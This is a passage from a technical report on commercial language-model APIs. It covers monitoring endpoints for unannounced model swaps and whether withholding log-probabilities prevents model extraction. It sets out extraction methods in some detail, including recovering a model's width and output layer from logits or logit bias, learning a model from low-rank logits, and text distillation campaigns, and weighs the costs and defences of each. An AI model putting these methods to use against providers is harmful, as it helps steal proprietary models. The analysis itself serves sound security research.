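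About two months later, many of the same researchers published a much cheaper text-only test. It uses the near-tied prompts described earlier, on which a tiny change in the model can make it output the same token every time. The table shows the main results of both studies, with costs for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Study | Test | Uses log-probabilities | AUC | Cost per year |
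|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Log-probability tracking | Yes | 91.5 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | Algebra questions | No | 87.8 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model Equality Testing | No | 67.0 | $146 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | No | 88 | $67 |
| 2026 | Near-tied prompts | No | 90 | $2.20 |

In 2025, monitoring without log-probabilities cost 1,000 to 2,400 times as much as monitoring with them and was still less accurate. Near-tied prompts reduce this factor to about 16 for a similar AUC. The comparison is rough because the 2026 study used nine models and a wider range of alterations. The original factor of 1,000 depended on the text-only tests available at the time as well as on the information the interface withheld.

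Each check with near-tied prompts needs only 15 draws, three from each of five prompts. If all five prompts were exactly tied and nothing had changed, each would give three identical replies with probability 1/4, and all five would do so about once in 1,000 checks. After a change that breaks all the ties, all five would do so in every check. Finding the prompts and recording 50 replies to each beforehand costs less than half a cent for the average commercial endpoint.

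Both methods have detected apparent changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent record of what had changed. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 2026 test detected persistent changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

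The text-only test also covers more of the market than tests that need log-probabilities. In the 2025 study, 23 per cent of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities (164 of 710). In the survey described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues found near-tied prompts on 78 per cent of endpoints, though they had excluded the more expensive ones.

Near-tied prompts lose their advantage when the provider fixes the temperature at 1, because the replies to a tied prompt then change only slightly after a small update, as in the calculation above. Hidden reasoning can also prevent the test. When an interface shows the reasoning, the monitor can use the first word of that reasoning. But two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the researchers couldn't apply the test there. GPT-6 Astra has a fixed temperature, reasoning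 that users can't switch off, and no log-probabilities, so neither of the two cheap tests would work on it as designed.

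## Does hiding log-probabilities stop a model from being copied?

Someone copying a model may want its token probabilities, its parameters or its abilities. Without log-probabilities, they need many samples to estimate the token probabilities, and they probably can't recover the parameters by plain sampling. Withholding log-probabilities does little to protect the model's abilities, because a copier can train another model on the text it generates.

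### How much a list of scores leaves open

Interfaces that return scores usually list only the most likely tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far apart two distributions can be and still fit the same list. It assumes that the interface returns the logits of the K most likely tokens, with the same unknown constant added to each. The list fixes the ratios between those tokens' probabilities, but every other token can have any logit up to the lowest one listed. The distributions that meet these conditions form the identified set.

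Its width is the largest total variation distance between any two of its members:

U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest listed logit, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the listed logits. The formula compares the two extremes, where the hidden tokens all have zero probability and where they are all as likely as the least likely listed token.

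Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the interface lists 20. The leader's logit is 0, the twentieth is −10, and the exponentials of the listed logits sum to Z = 1.2. Each hidden token can add at most e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0000454, to that sum, but all 99,980 together can add up to 4.54. The width is therefore 4.54/(1.2 + 4.54), or 0.79, so the hidden tokens could hold anywhere from none to 79 per cent of the probability, although each is at least 22,000 times less likely than the leader.

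Nie and colleagues measured the width at 3,200 positions on a small mathematics model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It averaged 0.908 for a list of 20 tokens and 0.809 for a list of 100. A list is usually more informative than this, because many commercial interfaces return true log-probabilities instead of logits with an unknown constant. True log-probabilities also reveal the total probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged 0.176 for a list of 20 on the same model. The average width then falls to 0.176 too, because only the division of that probability among the hidden tokens remains unknown.

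Repeated sampling can recover some of the information that a top-20 list leaves out. If the tokens missing from the list hold 3 per cent of the probability, 400 draws estimate that share with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A customer who has only relative scores for the listed tokens can therefore quickly estimate the constant needed to convert them into probabilities. Further draws gradually show how the remaining probability is divided among the missing tokens, provided the sampler doesn't truncate the distribution. Requesting the same list again doesn't reveal that division unless the customer can also change the logits.

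A copier may also know which public model the target was fine-tuned from. If the copier assumes that fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the average width for 20 relative scores falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But that assumption was wrong for this model, because fine-tuning raised at least one hidden logit by more than 5 at 21 per cent of positions.

### Copying an ability

Nie and colleagues tested whether matching a model's probabilities more closely also transfers its skill. They made a teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. They then trained students to copy the teacher, starting each one from the original Qwen3-0.6B. To calculate the share of the ability that a student recovered, they divided its improvement by the teacher's 40.6-point improvement.

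The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested on 500 problems. The KL column gives the divergence between teacher and student on Wikipedia text.

| What the student learned from | Training text | KL from teacher | Accuracy | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| All logits | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
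| Top-K scores | GSM8K questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All logits | GSM8K questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| The teacher's written solutions | GSM8K | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The student trained on 2,000 of the teacher's written solutions recovered nearly all of the ability, but its probabilities on Wikipedia text were much further from the teacher's than those of most students trained on scores. The student trained on top-K scores for GSM8K questions had a very low divergence but did little better than a student that had learned nothing from the teacher.

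Nie and colleagues report in their summary that full logits recovered 56 per cent of the ability "despite 99% KL closure". This is less surprising than it sounds, partly because the divergence was measured on the wrong kind of text for this purpose. Two models can predict an encyclopedia almost identically and still differ in how they solve a mathematics problem. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence values are only a check on whether the student has drifted in general.

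The students trained on scores also learned only the teacher's predictions of the next token within each question, and were never trained on its solutions, where the arithmetic is done. Training on full logits still transferred more than half of the ability, perhaps because each position gave 151,936 numbers that reflected the teacher's changed weights, and the student had started from the same weights as the teacher.

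The experiment therefore doesn't show that scores are generally less useful to a copier than text. A copier who can repeatedly request scores, choose a token and add it to the prefix will collect the teacher's solutions as well as the scores. A student trained on both solutions and logits recovered 102.6 per cent of the ability. With 500 test problems, an accuracy near 43 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or 5.5 points of recovered ability, so adding the scores may not have improved on training with the text alone.

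Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison with a teacher trained to write short Python programs. Training on top-K scores recovered 46 per cent of that ability, training on all logits 44 per cent, and training on generated text 100 per cent. Text was again the best source, but the large advantage of full logits over top-K scores disappeared, so that advantage seems to depend on the task.

The teacher and student also had the same architecture, size and starting weights, which a company copying GPT or Claude would not have. When the researchers used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion, training on top-K scores brought the student no closer to the teacher's distribution than training without a teacher did. They didn't test whether abilities transferred between these two models.

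Part of the mathematics teacher's improvement may have come from how it presented its answers. The test took the number after a special marker or, if there was no marker, the last number in the reply, so a model that solved the problem but then kept writing could fail. Presenting answers in the expected form should be easy to learn from examples, so 96 per cent may be too high an estimate for a harder skill. The result is still strong evidence that a provider can't protect an ability merely by hiding log-probabilities.

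### Recovering the output layer

Log-probabilities are much more important to someone who wants the model's parameters. A copier can find the model's width h from the logits for enough prompts, because these logit vectors all lie in a space of h dimensions. The copier puts the vectors side by side in a matrix Q, which equals WH, where W is the output layer and the columns of H are the model's internal vectors. Singular value decomposition then finds the independent directions in Q and gives each a strength, called a singular value. Without noise, exactly h of these values are above zero. The decomposition also gives W multiplied by an h-by-h matrix, which remains unknown because a model with different internal coordinates can produce the same logits.

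In tests on open models, Carlini and colleagues found the width of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, 8,192, to within about 2. After they aligned the coordinates, the recovered layer had an error of 0.00005 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. OpenAI confirmed that their width for gpt-3.5-turbo was correct but asked them not to publish it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness and estimates gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

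Counts from repeated sampling contain random errors, which add singular values to the matrix. To find the model's width, the copier must take enough draws that the largest singular value from the errors is smaller than the smallest one from the model. A rough calculation gives the number of draws needed.

Suppose a model has a width of 2,048, and the copier measures the logits of the same 8,192 tokens after each of 8,192 prompts. If the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about σ(√8,192 + √8,192), or 181σ. Suppose also that the logits have a standard deviation of 1 and that both W and the internal vectors look random, so the model uses all its dimensions about equally. The model's smallest singular value is then at least about 45, and σ has to be below about 0.25 to keep the largest singular value of the errors below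 that.

The logarithm of a count of m has a standard error of about 1/√m, so each token must appear about 16 times after every prompt to bring the error down to 0.25. If the rarest of the 8,192 tokens has a probability of one in a million, this takes 16 million draws per prompt, or about 130 billion in total.

Real models don't use their dimensions equally. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but Carlini and colleagues found only 757 dimensions, because rounding hid the weakest directions. If the smallest singular value that matters were a hundredth of the one in the example, the errors would have to be a hundred times smaller, which would take 10,000 times as many draws, or more than 10¹⁵.

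One experiment gives some support to the more favourable estimate. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random errors to the logits of a toy model of width 64. The estimated width was still correct when the errors were about as large as the logits themselves, but the 64th singular value was only 2.6 times the 65th, compared with about 25,000 times for errors of 0.0001. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. A copier could therefore find the width from counts too inaccurate to give a good copy of the layer.

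Carlini and colleagues also found the same width after storing the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with 8 or 4 bits each. That doesn't show that the attack would tolerate sampling error. Rounding the weights changes W but not its number of columns, so the new logits still lie in a space of the same dimension. Sampling errors differ from token to token and prompt to prompt, so they spread in every direction.

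A provider can deliberately add more misleading noise. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's output layer and multiplied them by random numbers on each run, which made the width look like 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a related defence that adapts a watermarking method to perturb the logits, making the number of independent directions hard to estimate.

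No published experiment appears to have recovered a model's width or output layer by counting sampled tokens. In the closest test, Chen and Gong used only the returned tokens to recover the 512-by-64 output layer of a small trained model. After alignment, the error was about a millionth per weight or less. But they relied on logit bias, which gives far more precise measurements than counting, and used rounding to find the logits' common level.

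Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, show that a copier can recover an approximate output layer from complete rankings of the vocabulary, even without scores. They also find that the attack fails if the interface ranks only a sufficiently small number of top tokens. Sampling has much the same limitation, because all the tokens that haven't appeared are tied at zero. After a million draws, those tokens would usually still make up most of the vocabulary.

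Even a perfect copy of the output layer would capture only a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the output layer contains 262 million parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers. Khilar gives a reason, again using a toy model, in which 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one earlier matrix could change without affecting any output. No number of exact scores could reveal those values, but a copier who wants only a model that behaves the same way wouldn't need them.

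### Learning a whole model from its logits

A model's logits also have a pattern across several tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges them in a larger matrix. Each row corresponds to an opening text, and each column to a possible continuation followed by one more token. Each entry is the logit of that last token after the opening text and the continuation. If the matrix has rank d, a copier can calculate any row as a weighted sum of d chosen rows. For one position, the output layer guarantees that the rank is at most h. Experiments show that many modern models also have approximately low-rank structure over longer continuations.

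A copier can therefore generate a reply to a prompt without sending that prompt, by combining the logits from unrelated prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn any model whose logit matrix is close enough to low rank. The algorithm produces a new model whose distribution over whole texts is close to the original's in total variation. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

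The theorem assumes an oracle that accepts any prefix and returns the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, though the proof still holds if these values contain small errors. It also assumes that the low-rank approximation improves quickly as the rank d grows, with an average error of at most 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell in proportion to only about d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover the models that Golowich and colleagues measured, a gap they acknowledge. They did use a simplified version of the algorithm to learn a rank-4,000 copy of a small story-writing model, but one of the copy's stories contained the garbled phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper".

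They assume access to logits because learning from samples alone can be extremely hard. A model of rank 2 can write a string of random bits and then a final bit that usually shows whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from such strings.

This doesn't protect a text-only interface if customers can supply the prefix. Suppose there are 100 bits and the final one is correct 90 per cent of the time. The copier supplies a string, draws the final bit 20 times and notes the more common answer. The copier then changes one bit of the string and draws another 20 times. The more common answer changes if that bit belongs to the subset and stays the same if it doesn't. Repeating this for every bit identifies the whole subset in about 2,000 draws. Repeated draws from a chosen prefix are therefore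 much more useful than the same number of texts generated without a prefix.

Building the oracle by sampling takes far more draws for an ordinary language model. The theorem's error measure averages the error in the logits over the whole vocabulary, weighting every token equally. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a thousand draws reveal at most 1,000 tokens, or 1 per cent of that average. Measuring every logit takes about a billion draws per prefix even at a high temperature, as calculated earlier, and a copy of rank 4,000 needs at least 4,000 prefixes, so the total is at least about 4 trillion draws. If logit bias is available, bisection on the returned tokens takes far fewer queries.

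A copy can be close to the original model in total variation without having accurate logits for very rare tokens, so a less demanding method might exist, but Golowich and colleagues' proof doesn't provide one.

### What the 2026 distillation campaigns collected

The copying that companies have reported relies on ordinary text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's interface doesn't return log-probabilities, so these exchanges almost certainly contained only text. Anthropic said the requests concentrated on complex reasoning, coding and tool use (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

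OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter of 12 February 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It said Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting models' written reasoning to a longer process, in which they generate synthetic training data, clean it and then train their models to prefer some replies over others. All of these steps can be done with text, without log-probabilities.

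In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned American developers about such copying in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names six Chinese companies and reports a total of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It also lists reasoning extraction among the more advanced methods.

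These accounts come from the companies that say they were copied and from their government. The three companies that Anthropic accused had not replied to Fox News when it published its report. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvement in the three companies' models "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic couldn't measure it precisely.

Sixteen million requests are useful for training but not for measuring rare tokens. If a customer used them all on OpenAI's headline about the mayor, the token "Polit" would appear about twice. For training, the requests would provide 8,000 times as many responses as the number of solutions that were enough for Nie and colleagues' student model to recover its teacher's mathematical ability.

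That student could read every step of the teacher's solutions, whereas commercial providers often hide some or all of their models' reasoning. Someone copying a model has less to learn from if they see only final answers, which may be why the reported campaigns also tried to extract the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning probably does more to protect an ability than hiding the answer's log-probabilities.

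## What does the sampling cost, and which restrictions remove information?

A million draws from Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $420 and are enough to estimate a token probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Some provider restrictions raise this cost, while others make the estimate impossible.

### The price of a million draws

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the same prices for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November. With a 100-token prompt and a one-token reply, a million requests use 100 million input tokens, which cost $400, and a million output tokens, which cost $20. Each draw therefore costs $0.00042.

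At that price, estimating the probability of "Sports" in OpenAI's headline test with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes 7,100 draws and costs $3, while doing the same for "Polit" takes 890 million draws and costs $374,000. Small models are much cheaper to sample, and a million draws from Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $10.50.

The prompt accounts for 95 per cent of the $420, so the bill depends mostly on how many times the customer pays for the prompt. Every row of the table uses Opus 5.5 prices, although Opus 5.5 doesn't offer the settings in the third and last rows.

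| What the customer requests | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million draws, one per request | $400 | $20 | $420 |
| The same, as a batch job | $200 | $10 | $210 |
| A million draws, 128 per request | $3 | $20 | $23 |
| A million draws from a 512-token prompt | $2,048 | $20 | $2,068 |
| The same, with the prompt cached | $102 | $20 | $122 |
| A million answers, each after 500 tokens of hidden reasoning | $400 | $10,020 | $10,420 |
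| One query that returns log-probabilities | $0.0004 | $0.00002 | $0.00042 |

According to OpenAI's documentation, a customer can set the number of completions per request from 1 to 128. OpenAI charges for the tokens generated in all of them, which implies that the customer pays for the prompt only once. But OpenAI warns that newer models reject this setting, even at a value of 1.

Caching gives a similar saving on long prompts. The provider stores its work on the prompt and charges less when another request starts with the same text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text. The 100-token prompt is probably too short to qualify, since AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists a 512-token minimum for Opus 5.5 on Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI also sets a minimum length. Padding the prompt to 512 tokens could reduce the bill from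 $420 to about $122, but the added text could change the probabilities being estimated.

Hidden reasoning raises the cost. According to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a page by the software vendor eesel, Anthropic bills reasoning as output on the earlier Opus 5. If the same holds for Opus 5.5, 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer make a million answers about 25 times as expensive. The answers are also less useful for estimating token probabilities, because they follow many different prefixes.

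GPT-4.1 is an older model whose interface has returned log-probabilities, so the cost of sampling can be compared with the cost of requesting them directly. At OpenAI's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, a million draws cost $208, while a single query for log-probabilities costs about $0.0002. The single query is also more accurate if the token is among the 20 whose log-probabilities are listed.

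### Restrictions that raise the price

A restriction removes information if two models with different probabilities would give the same replies with the same frequencies, however many queries the customer sent. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't remove information when the interface returns random draws without truncation, because different distributions eventually produce different counts. For extremely rare tokens, the information is recoverable only in theory, because measuring a probability of 10⁻²⁰ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent would cost about 4 quintillion dollars.

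The next table applies the price of $0.00042 per query to measurements from earlier sections, assuming no truncation and a temperature of 1 unless the customer can change it.

| Measurement | Setting | Cost with the setting | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Polit", standard error 0.1 | Returned scores | $0.00042 | $374,000 |
| The same | Logit bias | $0.17 | $374,000 |
| Gap of 10 between two logits, with 100,000 other tokens | Temperature | $76 | $924 |
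| Effect of a rewording on one probability, standard error 0.005 | Seed | $0.66 | $14 |

Removing logit bias matters more than any other restriction except withholding the log-probabilities themselves. If an interface withholds log-probabilities but accepts logit bias, rare tokens can still be measured with few samples. Removing the seed setting matters much less, though it means paired comparisons need more samples and prevents the search with calculated noise.

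Rate limits add time instead of money. They can make a measurement impossible during the model's lifetime, though in principle they don't remove information. At 1,000 requests a minute, a million draws take just under 17 hours. The attack by Carlini and colleagues took up to 40 million queries to find the width of one gpt-3.5-turbo model, which would take about four weeks at that rate. The 890 million draws for "Polit" would take about 20 months. The provider might well replace the model in that time, and the counts would then mix two distributions.

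### Restrictions that remove information

A cap on the number of times anyone can send the same prompt is stricter than a rate limit because waiting doesn't help. If the cap is 1,000 draws and a token never appears, the customer can't lower the rule of three's upper bound on its probability below 0.003. The cap has little effect on measurements that average over many prompts, such as the provenance test, which works well with one draw from each of a million prefixes.

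If the provider derives the seed from the request, the customer effectively gets only one draw per prompt but can still estimate averages over many prompts.

Truncation hides the original probabilities of the tokens it excludes, and greedy decoding hides the gaps between tokens' logits. Other settings determine whether this information can be recovered. With logit bias, greedy replies are enough to measure the gaps and, as Chen and Gong showed, sometimes even the exact logits. A bias or a higher temperature can also bring back a truncated token if the sampler applies it before truncating. Without logit bias, measuring rare tokens takes more samples if replies are drawn at random, and if all replies are greedy, the gaps can't be measured, apart from what rounding reveals about near-ties.

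### Fresh noise and fixed noise

A provider can also add random numbers to the logits before it draws a token. Suppose a model chooses between "sun" and "star", and the logit of "sun" is 2 higher, so "sun" has a probability of 0.881. On each query, the provider raises or lowers the gap by 1 with equal probability.

The probability of "sun" is then 0.953 on half of the queries and 0.731 on the other half. Over many draws, the share that return "sun" approaches the average, 0.842, instead of 0.881. Repetition averages out the coin flips but doesn't remove this error of 0.039. The sampling error falls to the same size after about 90 draws.

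A customer who knows how the provider generates the noise can correct for it, because only a gap of 2 would give an average of 0.842. Otherwise, the customer can't rule out a gap of 1.67 with no noise, which also fits the counts. If the interface returned the noisy gap itself, half of the readings would be 3 and half would be 1. The average of 100 readings would estimate the true gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.1, so fresh noise protects returned scores only weakly.

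The provider could instead toss the coin once per prompt and reuse the result whenever that prompt appears. If the toss raises the gap, the share of "sun" approaches 0.953 with repeated requests. The customer can't tell from the draws whether the true gap is 2 with 1 added or 4 with 1 subtracted. Fixed noise therefore removes information about the original probabilities after that prompt. It still averages out across prompts, so the average gap over 100 prompts would be off by only about 0.1.

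This problem doesn't affect someone who wants to know how the service behaves, because users receive the noisy distribution and counting samples measures it correctly.

### Noise modelled on a watermark

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* develops fixed noise as a defence against attacks that find a model's width. The defence resembles watermarks that raise the logits of a pseudo-random group of tokens, but it chooses the noise using a secret key and the model's internal vector for the prompt. The noise therefore varies between prompts but stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated.

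Noise that varies between prompts hides the model's width because it adds a new direction to each prompt's logits. Using the same noise for every prompt would add at most one direction in total, so the width would remain visible. Some watermarks derive their noise from the last few tokens, but the researchers avoid this because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens and receive identical noise.

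They tested the defence on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, using the complete logit vectors for 10,000 prompts. Adding 0.1 to half of the logits didn't stop the attack, and adding 0.5 left a visible bend in the singular values at 4,096. Adding 1 or 2 removed every sign of the width.

When every query had fresh noise, the defence failed once the attacker averaged about 40 readings of each prompt, about 40 times as many as without noise. Repeating a prompt doesn't help against fixed noise, so the researchers averaged results from different prompts instead. The defence still held after 50 such rounds, the most they tried, and they don't know whether more would break it.

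Some other kinds of noise failed to hide the width. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 also made the output much worse. Sorting the noise so that the largest values went to the tokens with the highest logits preserved their ranking, but the sorted noise revealed the width by itself because its order came from the model's logits.

The researchers' preferred defence multiplies the logits by a random number between 1 and 4, applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), and then adds noise. Softplus leaves large positive logits almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero.

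The table shows the effect on quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, so lower is better. The distance is the average total variation between the original and altered next-token distributions.

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Distance | Width hidden from the attacks tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0 | No |
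| Add 1 to a quarter of them | 54.6% | 3.73 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Add 2 to half of them | 49.3% | 4.49 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Add normally distributed noise to a quarter | 55.3% | 3.58 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 3.26 | 0.48 | No |
| Softplus, then normal noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | 0.50 | Yes |

Adding 2 to half of the logits, which matches the setting of a well-known watermark, lowered the model's MMLU score by 8.5 points. That is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing if each question has four options. The same change doubled the perplexity of GPT-2, a weaker model, from 19.3 to 38.8.

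The softplus defence barely changes MMLU scores and perplexity, but these tests probably miss most of the damage. The researchers generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always chooses the top token. Unlikely tokens matter much more at a temperature of 1. Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and the other 31,999 have logits of −5. The top token's probability is 99 per cent. With a multiplier of 1, softplus moves the other logits almost to zero and reduces the top token's probability to 41 per cent. A distance of 0.50 is very large for a service that samples at temperature 1, as the newer Claude models do.

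Someone who estimates probabilities by counting would never get closer to the original model than the distances in the table, which range from 0.14 to 0.50. The only evidence that the defence works comes from attacks by its designers, who also found ways to break two other versions of the softplus method.

### Other defences and their drawbacks

Carlini and colleagues discuss several defences against their attack, all of which have drawbacks. The simplest is to remove logit bias, which developers use to constrain a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack.

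Being able to ban tokens would still help someone measure probabilities from random draws. Banning "Politics" makes "Polit" the most likely token, so the gaps between "Polit" and the tokens below it take few samples to measure. The gap between "Polit" and "Politics" still takes many samples because no other token lies between them.

A provider could instead offer both logit bias and log-probabilities but not allow them in the same request. Carlini and colleagues say that having both makes their attack ten times cheaper, so separating them would make the attack more expensive but wouldn't remove the information. OpenAI had already separated two other settings in this way. Until 2023, a customer could have the API repeat a prompt and return the log-probability of each of its tokens in the same request.

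The provider could protect the width more thoroughly by replacing the model's final layer with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, so that the logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues call this inefficient because the size of the last layer would grow with the square of the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, it would have at least 10 billion parameters, compared with about 800 million for an ordinary layer in a model of width 8,192. The change would not stop someone from measuring individual probabilities.

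They also consider limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, 400 queries reveal at most 2,000, which is too few to find a width of 2,048. The provider would have to choose the limit independently of the real width, or the limit would reveal it. It would also have to record every customer's queries and pool them to stop one person from evading the limit with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

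### Detecting repeated requests

A provider can easily find a million identical prompts with one-token replies in its logs by computing a short fingerprint of each request and counting how often each one recurs. A halving search leaves a different pattern: the prompt stays the same while the bias on one token changes by smaller and smaller amounts.

Many legitimate customers also repeat requests. Software that checks whether a service is running may send the same short prompt every minute, about 44,000 times a month. Researchers who use a model as a judge may grade each text 20 times, and survey researchers have drawn 100 answers per prompt. Chauvin and colleagues' monitors send the same tiny prompts every hour.

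A threshold of 10,000 identical requests a day would not affect any of these customers, but it would miss most published measurements and mainly catch people who measure rare tokens. Niu and colleagues need only 10 draws per word to look for training data in commercial models, and the provenance test can use a different prompt for every draw.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if few customers were using repeated sampling to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 is doing so, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. About 10 of every 11 flagged customers would then be innocent.

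No published study appears to have measured how well a provider can detect repeated sampling from a language model. Carlini and colleagues cite detectors for older kinds of model stealing and for adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They warn that attackers can often defeat such detectors and that a robust one would need to improve on the best existing methods. Customers who vary their requests or spread them over many accounts are harder to detect, and the accounts that Anthropic alleged were used for distillation averaged only about 670 exchanges each.

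### What honest users lose

Withholding log-probabilities hurts auditors of memorized text the most. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 offers neither token probabilities nor control over decoding, so outsiders can't apply their audit method to it. OpenAI used to return the log-probability of every token in a 50-token passage in one request. The 250,000 draws calculated earlier for such a passage would cost about $30 at Opus 5.5 prices, and they require an interface that accepts prefilling.

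Fixing the temperature at 1 prevents the cheap test for unannounced model changes and stops developers from making replies more predictable. Removing seeds makes results harder to reproduce and stops outsiders from using seeds to check that a provider is running the advertised model.

Returning only greedy replies, or deriving the seed from the request, would make replies reproducible, but users couldn't check an answer by asking several times or replace a reply they dislike by asking again. Truncation does ordinary users little harm, because most of the tokens it removes would make the text worse. It mainly affects auditors who want to know what the model might produce with a different sampler.

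Anthropic allows only one completion per request, which makes repeated grading more expensive, though caching removes most of the extra cost. Grading a 10,000-token document 20 times with Opus 5.5 costs about $0.80 without caching and $0.09 with it. If Anthropic allowed 20 completions in one request and charged for the document once, it would cost $0.04.

Rate limits slow down large evaluations as much as they slow down attacks. A per-prompt cap shared by all customers could even block someone who had never sent the prompt, because other customers would quickly use up the allowance for popular test questions. Noise affects every user, including those who send each prompt only once.
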